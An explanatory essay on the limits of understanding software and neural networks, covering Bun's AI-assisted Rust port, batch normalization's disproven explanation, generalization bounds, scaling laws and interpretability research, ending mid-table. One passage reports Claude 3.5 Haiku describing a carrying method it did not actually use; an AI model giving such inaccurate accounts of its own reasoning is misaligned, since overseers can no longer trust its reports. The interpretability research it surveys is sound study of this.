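Many engineers think a program no longer needs anyone to understand the theory behind it. On this view, tests record what the program should do, modules limit how much anyone has to know at once, and an AI system can explain any part on request.

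In 1972, before Naur's essay, David Parnas proposed that each module of a program should hide one design decision, so that programmers could change that decision without touching the other modules. This works as long as a change stays within the boundaries somebody foresaw. Bun's message fault arose because the user's code could run in the middle of a function whose programmers had not expected it.

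The port is strong evidence for the value of tests. Mitchell Hashimoto, a well-known software engineer whom Willison quotes, concluded that the choice of programming language used to be "LOCK IN" and increasingly isn't. That choice is one of the most fundamental in a program, and Sumner reversed it in 11 days, with only 19 faults known two months later. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* attaches two conditions, however: an extremely thorough test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well. The second condition supports much of Naur's point. The compiler accepted the empty stand-ins, but Sumner recognised them as a failure because he knew what the functions were for.

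The evidence for AI explanations is thinner. The best of it may be that agents worked out from Bun's code how long each piece of memory had to last, well enough to produce a working translation, though its programmers had never written this down in full. Reviewing agents that saw only a few changed lines also found real faults. In both cases the agents were working out what the code does, which can be checked by running it. But if a programmer never recorded why the shop rounds the tax on each item, an AI system reading the code can offer a plausible guess, such as that the law requires it, and the tests will pass whether or not the guess is right.

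A fairer test of Naur's claim would repeat his story with AI. A team that had never seen Bun would extend it with the help of agents, and Bun's original programmers would judge whether the additions used the design or damaged it. The port cannot settle whether Naur is right, because Sumner filled group A's role throughout.

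## Training neural networks: methods whose explanations failed

Naur's group A could explain its compiler because its members had decided how it should work. Nobody decides on the numbers inside a neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models and image classifiers. Engineers choose the network's general form and the data, and a training procedure finds the numbers by making many small corrections. The engineers know every step of that procedure because they wrote it, but explanations of why some of its most useful parts work have turned out to be wrong, and others have no generally accepted explanation.

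### One weight, one correction

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed activation function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The neurons form layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. In an image classifier, the first inputs are the pixels' colour values, and the final outputs are scores for labels such as "cat" and "ship".

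The loss measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones on a set of training examples. For each weight, the training program works out the slope, which is how quickly the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. The list of all the slopes is the gradient. Gradient descent moves every weight a short way downhill:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope.

A single neuron with one weight w and no activation function outputs wx for the input x. If x is 2, the correct output is 10, and w is currently 3, the neuron outputs 6 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the squared error, (10 − 2w)², with respect to w is −4(10 − 2w), or −16 here. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is 3 + 0.05 × 16 = 3.8. The output is now 7.6 and the squared error is 5.76, and further steps bring w closer to 5.

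With a learning rate of 0.3, the same step would take w to 7.8 and raise the loss to 31.36, and the next step would raise it further. Each step multiplies the distance from 5 by 1 − 8 × the learning rate, so w approaches 5 only if the learning rate is below 0.25. If the input were 4 instead of 2, the limit would be 0.0625.

Real training does the same with millions or billions of weights, usually for a batch of examples at a time. Engineers then test the network on examples that were not used in training, and if it does badly, they change some settings and start again.

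### Is complexity to blame?

Learning opacity means not knowing why a training procedure produces the neural network that it does. It differs from prediction opacity, which means not knowing how the finished network gets from an input to its output. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Joachim Stein and Eric Raidl (2026) define learning opacity as a lack of understanding of how the weights change during training and of other training behavior, such as how quickly the loss falls. They point out that lack of access isn't the cause, since researchers can record everything. They attribute the opacity to three properties that training shares with complex natural systems: sensitivity to the starting point, feedback, and sensitivity to outside conditions.

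A standard example of sensitivity to starting values is the rule that replaces x with 4x(1 − x). Applied ten times, it turns 0.51 into 0.530 and 0.52 into 0.996. Engineers draw a neural network's initial weights at random, and Stein and Raidl cite an experiment in which the same network learned with one spread of initial weights and failed to learn with another.

However, that failure has a short explanation. Suppose every neuron has n inputs and replaces negative sums with zero. If the initial weights average zero and have variance v, each layer multiplies the mean square of the signals by about nv/2. With v = 1/n, the mean square halves at every layer, so after thirty layers it has shrunk about a billionfold. With v = 2/n, it stays the same. An engineer who knows this can predict which network will be hard to train. Stein and Raidl also accept that the exact starting values matter less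 than the distribution they come from, so training is less like the weather than their comparison suggests.

Feedback arises because each weight affects the slopes of the others. If a signal x passes through weight a and then weight b, the output is abx, and the slope for a is proportional to b. Stein and Raidl suggest that such loops may be why nobody has useful equations for the fine detail of realistic training. Researchers have to rely on experiments instead, which may favour the result they hope for or use loosely defined concepts. But feedback can't be enough to cause opacity, because deep linear networks, which are longer versions of this two-weight chain, have it too. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists them among the cases that simple mathematics describes completely.

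The best support for Stein and Raidl's argument comes from the training data, which they treat as the outside conditions. They cite an experiment in which changing one training image reversed a network's answers on 16 of 30 test images. The change was too slight for anyone to see, so nobody could have predicted the reversals by looking at the image.

Stein and Raidl conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible, and that trying to reduce it without building simpler algorithms from the outset "might be a pipe dream". This doesn't follow, because the atmosphere has all three properties and meteorologists still understand storms well enough to predict roughly how warmer seas will affect them. Stein and Raidl themselves suggest looking for a coarser description of training. Their argument is good reason to doubt that anyone will ever follow a large network weight by weight, but people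 could understand a great deal without doing so.

### Batch normalization

In 2015, two researchers at Google published a method that made deep networks much easier to train. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, take the values that one neuron produces for a batch of examples, subtract their mean μ, and divide by their standard deviation:

x̂ = (x − μ)/√(σ² + ε), y = γx̂ + β.

Here σ² is the variance of the values in the batch, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training adjusts γ and β along with the weights, so the network can restore the original scale if that helps.

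If a neuron outputs 2, 4, 6 and 8 for a batch of four pictures, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.24, so the normalized values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If a correction to earlier layers then doubles the outputs to 4, 8, 12 and 16, the normalized values stay the same. Because the mean and standard deviation come from the whole batch, the network's response to one picture during training depends on which other pictures are in the batch. After training, engineers replace the batch mean and variance with fixed values.

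The method let an image classifier reach its previous accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps, and a group of networks that used it beat the best published result on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition.

Ioffe and Szegedy argued that batch normalization speeds up training by reducing what they called "internal covariate shift." Covariate shift is the statistical term for a change in the kind of input a system receives, and it was already known that a trained system has to readjust when this happens. In a deep network, every correction to the early layers changes the inputs of the later ones, so the later layers have to keep readjusting.

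It is a sensible explanation, and people soon treated it as established. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) credits Ioffe and Szegedy with identifying an important problem and offers another way to remove the shift.

### Alchemy

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht received an award at the field's main conference for a paper they had written ten years earlier. Rahimi said in the acceptance talk that machine learning had become "alchemy". He granted that alchemists had contributed to metallurgy, dyeing and glass-making, but said they had also believed they could turn base metals into gold. He thought such knowledge was good enough for sharing photographs but not for health care.

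Batch normalization was one of his examples. Everyone said that it worked by reducing internal covariate shift. Rahimi asked whether his audience wouldn't like to see a theorem or an experiment showing that less shift means faster training, or that batch normalization reduces the shift at all. He even asked for a definition. (Ioffe and Szegedy had given one in words, but it didn't tell anyone which number to measure.)

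Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI research, objected publicly within days that engineering has often come before theory. People had telescopes before a theory of optics, steam engines before thermodynamics and aeroplanes before aerodynamics. He also thought the demand for theory had done harm, because it had once led researchers to abandon neural networks for years despite good evidence that they worked.

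LeCun is broadly right about the history, and Heaviside's operators are another example of a method that worked before anyone could justify it. But that addresses only part of Rahimi's complaint. He had asked for an experiment as well as a theorem, and researchers could check whether a published explanation was true without a finished theory of deep learning.

### Putting the shift back

Santurkar, Tsipras and two colleagues at MIT made that check the following year in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). They trained three versions of a standard network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One version had no batch normalization, one had it, and the third had it with random noise added immediately after each batch normalization layer. They changed the noise's mean and spread at every step, so that the later layers received constantly shifting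 inputs.

The noisy network trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalization, and much better than the one without, although its inputs were less stable than those of either. If the usual explanation were right, the noise should have undone most of the benefit of batch normalization. Adding the same amount of noise to the network without batch normalization stopped it from learning at all.

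Santurkar and colleagues also tried a second measure, in case the harmful kind of shift was something other than a change in mean and spread. They calculated each layer's gradient, updated all the earlier layers, and calculated it again. A large difference means that the first gradient was out of date once the earlier layers had changed. By this measure, batch normalization often made the shift worse. In a 25-layer network without activation functions, the plain version had almost no shift. The normalized version trained far better, even though its gradients before and after the update were nearly unrelated.

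These results show that reducing the shift in inputs can't be the main reason batch normalization worked in these networks, though shifting inputs may still be harmful in other networks.

### A smoother landscape, with conditions

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization makes the loss smoother, meaning that its slope changes more gradually. On a smoother loss, a gradient stays accurate over a longer distance, so the program can take bigger steps. In the example with one weight, increasing the input from 2 to 4 made the loss curve four times as sharply and cut the largest usable learning rate to a quarter. Early in training, the gradient varied nearly a hundred times less along a step with batch normalization than without it.

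They also proved a theorem. In simplified form, if G is the size of the gradient with respect to the layer's outputs, then

(G with normalization)² ≤ (γ²/σ²) × [(G without)² − two terms that are never negative].

Santurkar and colleagues expect σ to be larger than γ in practice. When it is, the gradient shrinks, so the loss changes less for the same change in those outputs.

The theorem covers a single normalization layer at a single moment and treats γ and β as constants, although training changes both. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) gives a similar result and says the large reduction occurs "in certain situations", for instance when γ is smaller than σ. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) instead attributes the speed to normalization separating the length of a neuron's list of weights from its direction, so that training can adjust the two separately.

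Another MIT experiment makes the smoothing account more plausible. Santurkar and colleagues replaced the standard deviation with other measures of size, such as the average absolute value. These versions made the distributions of inputs shift more than in a plain network, but smoothed the loss about as much as batch normalization did and trained about as well. So fast training accompanied smoothing even without stable inputs, though some other effect of normalization may cause both. Santurkar and colleagues also left open why batch normalization improves accuracy on new examples, and offered only a guess.

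### Leaving out the normalization

Transformers, the networks behind language models, mostly use a variant called layer normalization. It calculates the mean and standard deviation across all the values in a layer for one example, so it doesn't need a batch. For years engineers thought some kind of normalization was essential.

*Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows that it isn't. Zhu and colleagues noticed that a plot of a normalization layer's outputs against its inputs often looks like a stretched S. They replaced the whole layer with a function of that shape, which they called Dynamic Tanh:

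DyT(x) = γ tanh(αx) + β.

The function tanh(x) is close to x when x is near 0 and levels off at 1 and −1. With α = 0.5, γ = 1 and β = 0, an input of 1 becomes 0.46 and an input of 10 becomes 0.9999. Training adjusts α, γ and β. The layer processes each number separately, without calculating a mean or variance. Transformers built this way matched or beat the usual kind. *SCALAR* (2025) takes this as a sign that normalization may help mainly by squashing extreme values.

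Later work complicates this a little. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) uses the formula for layer normalization to derive another S-shaped function, and finds that it treats extreme values more like normalization than Dynamic Tanh does. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports a third function, based on the bell curve and found through a large-scale search, that outperformed both Dynamic Tanh and the normalization layers on images, speech and DNA. Its advantage seems to come from doing better on new examples, not from fitting the training data more closely.

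None of this refutes the smoothing account of batch normalization, since a squashing function may also smooth the loss, and transformers differ from the networks that Santurkar and colleagues studied. But it shows how poorly engineers could predict the effect of a change. They all knew the formula for layer normalization, but hardly anyone suspected that they could remove the mean and variance from it.

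### Networks that can memorize noise

People also couldn't explain why large networks do well on examples they haven't seen. Classical learning theory guarantees that a network's error rates on training examples and on new ones will be close if the set of functions it could have learned is limited enough. The guarantee doesn't cover a network that could fit any labels, because a perfect training score would then be no evidence that it will do well on new examples.

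Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether successful image classifiers were limited in this way. They gave each CIFAR-10 photograph a random label, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled a truck. A network with 1.6 million weights learned the random labels perfectly, but was right on only 9.78% of new pictures, about what guessing would achieve. When trained on the true labels with the same settings, it again scored 100% in training but got 85.75% of new pictures right.

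The usual ways of discouraging memorization didn't explain the difference. When Zhang and colleagues used two of them, accuracy on new pictures rose only to about 89%. A larger network learned about 95% of the random labels for a million ImageNet pictures in a thousand classes. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the standard measures of a network's capacity could not explain why it did well on real data.

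In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) replies that the explanation had been available for decades. He shows that much simpler methods behave the same way. One is a polynomial with powers up to x¹⁵⁰ and a penalty that grows with the power. When the data lie on a straight line, it fits a straight line, because the penalty discourages higher powers, but it can still bend through every point of pure noise. He argues that which of the possible functions a method prefers matters, not how many it could fit.

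An old theorem makes this exact. Before seeing the training data, give every possible network a weight P, so that the weights add up to no more than 1. Then, for n independent examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new examples ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ))/2n].

One can choose P to assign about 2⁻ᵏ to a network that compresses to k bits. Suppose that a network trained on 50,000 pictures makes no training errors and compresses to 8,000 bits. With δ = 0.05, its error on new pictures is at most 24%. A network that has memorized 50,000 random labels can't compress that far, because it has to store an arbitrary choice among ten classes for each picture, which takes about 166,000 bits in total. The formula then gives a limit of 107%, which correctly guarantees nothing. The same theorem therefore distinguishes the two networks that had seemed puzzling together. Wilson reports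 that a bound of this type limits the error of a real network with millions of weights to 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, think that this type of answer is incomplete because it needs an additional assumption, that the simple functions are the ones that suit real data. The classical guarantees hold whether or not the world is simple. How simple a function is also depends on the language used to describe it, since a change of language can make a short description long. Sterkenburg et al. accept that bounds like Wilson's can be informative, but only when the networks that fit the data happen to be compressible under the chosen P.

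The theorem is true for any data, and Wilson is right that it deals with the apparent contradiction in Zhang's results. But someone has to train the network and compress it before the theorem gives a number, and the theorem doesn't explain why training on photographs produces a compressible network. Gaussian elimination also works better than expected on everyday inputs, and the same kind of explanation is missing there.

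Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks seem to tend toward more compressible solutions. Zhang and colleagues had looked for an explanation in gradient descent, which in simple linear models always finds a solution with small weights. But Wilson cites experiments in which researchers guessed weights at random until a network fitted the data. These networks did about as well on new examples as networks trained by gradient descent, which makes gradient descent less likely to be the main explanation.

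### Scaling laws

Engineers can often predict how well a large language model will do before they train it, even though they can't explain its training. The best-known formula for this comes from work by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss on new text, N is the number of weights, and D is the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text. Engineers find E, A, B, α and β by training a range of smaller models and fitting the formula to the results.

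The exponents are small. If α is 0.3, roughly what Hoffmann and colleagues found, using ten times as many weights halves the second term, and halving it again takes another factor of ten. The formula also shows that once A/N^α is much smaller than B/D^β, money is better spent on more text than on more weights. This makes the law useful to someone who has a fixed budget and can afford only one attempt.

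Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws with the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Hooke, which also summarized measurements. Kepler published laws that predicted the planets' positions most of a century before Newton explained those laws. Researchers have proposed several explanations for scaling laws. Wilson cites work in which bounds like the one above reproduce the DeepMind formula, and other work that finds scaling laws in linear models, where the mathematics is easier. But researchers have not agreed on an explanation, and without one it is hard to know how far beyond the fitted models the law can be trusted. L is also an average over all kinds of text, so we can't tell from a forecast of L which tasks the model will be able to do.

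### The theory in 2026

Simon and his thirteen co-authors argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging, and propose to call it "learning mechanics". As evidence they cite networks whose training can be solved exactly, simplified cases such as infinitely wide networks, and regularities such as scaling laws. Some of the theory already lets engineers find good settings on a small model and use them on a large one, which saves repeating the search at full scale.

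They write that understanding "remains primitive" and that engineers still find most of their methods by trial and error. LeCun had used the steam engine and the aeroplane to defend working without a theory, but they use the same examples as a reason to work on one.

Stein and Raidl's paper, which came out two months later, disagrees with Simon and colleagues' paper less than its much more pessimistic tone suggests. Simon and colleagues also say that the obstacle is complexity, since nothing in the training process is hidden. They want a theory of averages and totals, like the theory of gases, rather than predictions of individual weights, and Stein and Raidl allow that a coarser description might work. It is harder to answer the objection that Sterkenburg and colleagues published in August with such a theory. A theory of how training proceeds would still need to explain what makes photographs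 and sentences suited to it, and Simon and colleagues admit that real data have "defied simple characterization".

Simon and colleagues insist that the new theory make numerical predictions that experiments could show to be false. Scaling laws would be a good test case. Engineers now get α and β by fitting them to models they have already trained. A theory that could calculate both from the data and the network's design before training would be a real advance. Simon and colleagues list predicting scaling laws among their ten open problems.

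## What can be explained inside a trained language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes billions of calculations. Engineers can read every weight and repeat every step. Doing a billion of the multiplications by hand, at one per second, would take about 32 years. Someone who finished the whole calculation would get the same token as the computer but still not know why the model produced that token rather than another.

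This is prediction opacity, though Stein and Raidl define it slightly differently, as not knowing which patterns in the world the network has encoded. The engineers who built the network have little advantage here, because training set the weights. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a post by the AI company Anthropic about its own models, says the models' strategies "arrive inscrutable to us". But a network is easier to study than Thompson's circuit, which nobody managed to simulate. Researchers can copy a network exactly, change any number in it and run it again.

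Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain networks by "uncovering their underlying causal mechanisms" (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*). Researchers look for parts of a network that stand for something recognisable, such as "this number ends in 6", and then work out how those parts affect one another.

### Addition on a circle

The most complete explanations concern very small networks. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, where counting starts again from 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 is 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The network received the numbers only as 113 distinct symbols.

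The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on pairs it had never seen, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, it quickly became almost perfect on the unseen pairs too. Researchers call such a late jump in accuracy "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network adds by turning round a circle. A clock shows how this works. Each hour is 30°, so 9 o'clock is at 270°, and adding five hours means turning a further 150°. The total is 420°, the same position as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network doesn't store the angles themselves. It stores their cosines and sines, and combines them using the angle-sum identities:

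cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B
sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.

The cosines of 270° and 150° are 0 and −0.866, and their sines are −1 and 0.5. The identities give 0.5 and 0.866, the cosine and sine of 60°.

The network then has to choose an answer. It scores each candidate, at angle C, by

cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C.

The score is 1 when C is at the same position as A + B, and lower everywhere else. On the clock, an answer of 2 scores 1, an answer of 3 scores 0.87, and an answer of 8, on the opposite side, scores −1. The network never has to subtract 12, or 113, because a full turn leaves the cosine and sine unchanged.

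With 113 positions on the circle, the numbers on either side of the right answer score 0.998, barely less than the right answer's score of 1. The network therefore uses five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On a circle of frequency k, the number n lies k × n/113 turns from the start. An answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998 on the circle of frequency 14, because 14 × 8 is 112, almost exactly one turn, but it scores −0.99 on the circle of frequency 35. If the five circles count equally, the right answer totals 5 and no wrong answer totals more than about 2.6.

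Nanda and colleagues tested this account. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any of the five frequencies made the network's loss much worse, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. They also replaced the outputs of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, and the network made no more mistakes than before.

The explanation also helped with learning opacity. At each point in training, Nanda and colleagues could measure how well the network would do with only the five frequencies. The circles began to form after about 1,400 passes and were largely in place by 9,400, before the network did well on new pairs. Its performance on new pairs jumped when weight decay, which keeps pushing weights towards zero during training, removed the memorised answers. The researchers still couldn't predict when a jump would happen,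 and they needed much manual work to explain a network that does one kind of sum.

A good fit alone could also point to the wrong method. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares the clock method with a rival called "pizza", which uses the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. On artificial scores that followed the pizza method, the clock formula explained 81% of the variation, and the pizza formula did equally well on scores that followed the clock method. Nanda and colleagues' 95% is well above that, and they also examined the intermediate steps.

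*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the same trigonometric method in another network, which generates images and had learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

### How a large model adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, was small for a commercial model but far larger than Nanda's network. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how the model handled a range of short prompts, including 36 + 59.

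Researchers studying a language model could not simply examine its neurons, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. One likely reason is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate the layers of neurons, using 30 million units called features. A penalty during training kept most features inactive at any one time. People can often label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

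In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe how to turn these features into an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps leading to one token of output. Each feature active on the prompt is a node. An arrow from one feature to another shows the first feature's contribution to the second, calculated by multiplying the first feature's activity by the weight of the connection. The contributions add up exactly, partly because the researchers hold fixed the model's attention, the part of a transformer that moves information from one token to another.

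Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. A program removes the nodes and arrows that have little influence on the output, typically keeping a tenth of the nodes and four-fifths of the explanation. The researchers then group related features by hand. Since the imitation is imperfect, the graph also includes "error nodes", which make up the difference from the real model but have no known meaning.

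For 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths. One deals with rough size. Features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other deals with the last digit. A feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 leads to one for a sum ending in 5. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and the model answers 95. (Ameisen and colleagues' fuller account divides the first path into two, with different degrees of precision.)

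The graph describes the imitation, so the researchers had to test it on the real model. They did this by reversing the activity of groups of features. When they reversed the features for a last digit of 6, the last-digit path weakened, the rough-size path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. That looks as if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the rough size. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for 9 should have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues therefore caution against reading too much into the exact numbers. The experiment is better evidence for the division into two paths than for any detailed account of how they combine.

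Ameisen and colleagues cite two groups that had reached similar conclusions by other means. Nikankin and others found that language models add with a "bag of heuristics" of this kind, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found signs of the clock method, with separate calculations for different moduli. The two descriptions overlap, since a number's last digit is its value modulo 10. But some of Haiku's features, such as one for numbers starting with 95, don't fit on a circle. Perhaps there is no single correct way to divide such a calculation into parts.

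Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This correctly describes the schoolbook method, but the graph showed no sign that Haiku had used it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums separately. The pupils in Hurst and Huntley's study had a different problem, since they could often carry out a method without being able to explain it.

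### What else the graphs reveal

Some findings would have been very hard to guess without looking inside the model. The "6 + 9" feature is also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to supply the year. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for "9 + 9", the model wrote 1998.

Another graph shows how Haiku writes a rhyming couplet. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began. When the researchers put a word of their own choice at that point in 25 other poems, the model ended the line with it 70% of the time. They found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan, or the imitation may lack the relevant features.

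One graph helps to explain why Haiku, when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, named a famous paper that he did not write. In conversations with a user, features that lead Haiku to say it can't answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The features for familiar names were weakly active in this case, although the model evidently did not know any of Karpathy's papers. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Their account also led them to expect that switching on the features for unfamiliar names would make the model decline a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, but it did not, so something else must also affect whether the model answers.

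### About a quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter. Even in these examples, the researchers think they have found only a small fraction of what the model does.

Their judgement of what is satisfying is subjective, but Ameisen and colleagues also give some measurements. In a smaller, 18-layer model, they replaced all the neurons with features and left out the error nodes. This imitation predicted the same next token as the original only half the time, on a test that excluded tokens the original could predict very easily. When they changed features in both the imitation and the real model, the effects were fairly similar one layer on but diverged in later layers, so short paths through a graph are more trustworthy than long ones.

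The method fails on some prompts. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer, B, mainly to a feature for text that follows "(B)". It didn't show how the model had recognised 1945, because that step depends on attention, which the method holds fixed and therefore can't explain. After investigating further, Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to mark the correct answer, but could only partly work out how the model uses them. In another prompt, a request written with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

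The labels researchers give to features can also be wrong. When Ameisen and colleagues labelled the addition features from ordinary text, they made many mistakes. For example, they mistook the "6 + 9" feature for one that responds to any sum ending in 5. They could check each addition label against all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, but nobody can list every case for a feature related to refusing a request.

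*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes how Goodfire, another company, tried circuit tracing on a mechanism that researchers already knew. This is a sensible test of the method, but it is possible only where a known mechanism exists. Outsiders also can't repeat the experiments on Haiku itself, because Anthropic has not released its weights.

### Words that a model is ready to use

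In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a different kind of tool in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It takes a model's internal state partway through its work and lists the words that this state makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later, rather than tracing the model's steps.

At each layer, a transformer holds a list of numbers, h, for every token in the text. The final layer's list determines the next word. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change in h would alter the final list, and averaged the result over a thousand texts to get a table J for each layer. If raising one number in h by 0.01 raises some number in the final list by 0.03 on average, the corresponding entry in J is 3. The word scores are then

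scores = U × norm(J × h),

where "norm" rescales the list and U is the model's own table for turning a final list into word scores. A standard function turns these scores into probabilities, without changing their order. The averaging matters because the effect on a single text may depend on peculiarities of that text. Gurnee and colleagues call the tool the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of this kind.

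Researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later and larger model than Haiku, to count to five and introspect deeply. The model only counted to five, but as it did so the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the instruction nor the answer, along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". In other cases the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in code or identified a protein's function.

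Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the states that a few such words can describe. Most of the model's internal features lie outside it. According to Anthropic's summary, once "France" is in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, the model still produced fluent text and recalled simple facts, but it did poorly at more complex reasoning.

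This may be part of why Haiku misdescribed how it added. If a model can report only a small part of its processing, the features for last digits may lie outside that part, and the model may instead give an explanation it learned from text. But the two studies used different models, so this is only a guess.

Gurnee and colleagues also used their account to predict the effect of a change in training. If a model reasons with concepts that it is ready to talk about, then training what it says when interrupted should also affect how it behaves when it is not interrupted. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in the original situations, without the interruption, and removing the new concepts from the J-space largely reversed the improvement. I find this more convincing than any list of words because the prediction could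 easily have been wrong.

In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that match a single token, and in roughly the first third of the model's layers its lists are mostly unreadable. It can show that "France" is present, but not which calculation put it there. The limit on how many words a state can combine and still count as part of the J-space is also somewhat arbitrary.

The paper compares the J-space to the "global workspace" of a neuroscience theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when many parts of the brain can use it. The paper takes no position on whether language models have experiences. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces outside experts Anthropic invited to comment, including two neuroscientists who developed the version of the theory that inspired much of the work. In *Does Claude possess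 a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say that they exchanged several rounds of questions with an Anthropic researcher and that the paper changed partly in response. Their commentary is therefore closer to a referee's report than to an independent test.

Other people can try the lens, since it also works on models with public weights. Hugging Face's *J-Space* aims to reproduce a small example on one of these models, and concludes that the work shows neither that Claude has subjective experiences nor that it lacks them. A small example on another model can show that the lens is usable, but it can't confirm the larger claims about Claude.

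### How much to hope for

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the case for this research in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He argued that nobody can stop the progress of AI but people can still steer it. He wrote that every advance in interpretability "quantitatively increases our ability to look inside models", a line that the Federation of American Scientists quotes in support of more public effort. He hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

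The following month, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, replied that years of effort had "failed to provide insight into AI behavior". They blamed a mistaken assumption underlying the field, that people can explain such a complex system by working up from its small parts. They pointed out that Google DeepMind had just cut back its own work. The version on AI Frontiers' website says that DeepMind's researchers had given lower priority to sparse autoencoders, their leading method, which also breaks a network's activity into features. The newsletter version makes the much larger claim that DeepMind had given lower priority to mechanistic interpretability as a whole.

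"Failed to provide insight" was already too strong in May 2025. Researchers had found that Haiku used two paths to reach the answer 95, and that the same feature helped it to date a journal, neither of which anyone could have learned by watching it answer. But Lindsey and colleagues' conclusions support part of the criticism. They call "massive complexity" their most consistent finding, even for simple prompts, and think that only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe the model's mechanisms faithfully. If nobody could understand that graph, people would still not understand how the model works.

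The disagreement depends partly on what people want an explanation to do. Nanda and colleagues explained nearly everything their network does, and nobody has come close to that for a large language model. Amodei's comparison with MRI sets a lower standard, since a scan can show a doctor where something is wrong without tracing the brain's individual cells. The Jacobian lens is also closer to a scan than to a full account, and it seems to have done better because it does not trace every step. That supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's preference for coarser descriptions, although the lens came from a laboratory whose approach they were criticising.

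Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda now leads, also adopted more pragmatic aims in 2025. It no longer treats complete reverse engineering as the main goal, and prefers to judge a method by whether it helps with a specific problem better than simpler methods do. This makes progress easier to measure, but a method can meet the standard even if nobody knows how the network produces its answers.

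## What the cases share, where they differ, and whether reliability is enough

An interpretability team that judges its tools only by whether they help has made the same choice as engineers in most of the earlier cases, who used what worked and left the explanation for later. The table shows what people knew in the meantime. The rows for Heaviside and optimal control cover the years before the explanation was found, and the other rows cover what is known in 2026.

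| Case | Its steps | Proof that results are correct | Why it does well in practice | Where it fails | What a change would do | How long an explanation took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviside's operators | Known | None | Not known in general | Known case by case | Known case by case | Over 20 years for the algebra, longer for the divergent series |
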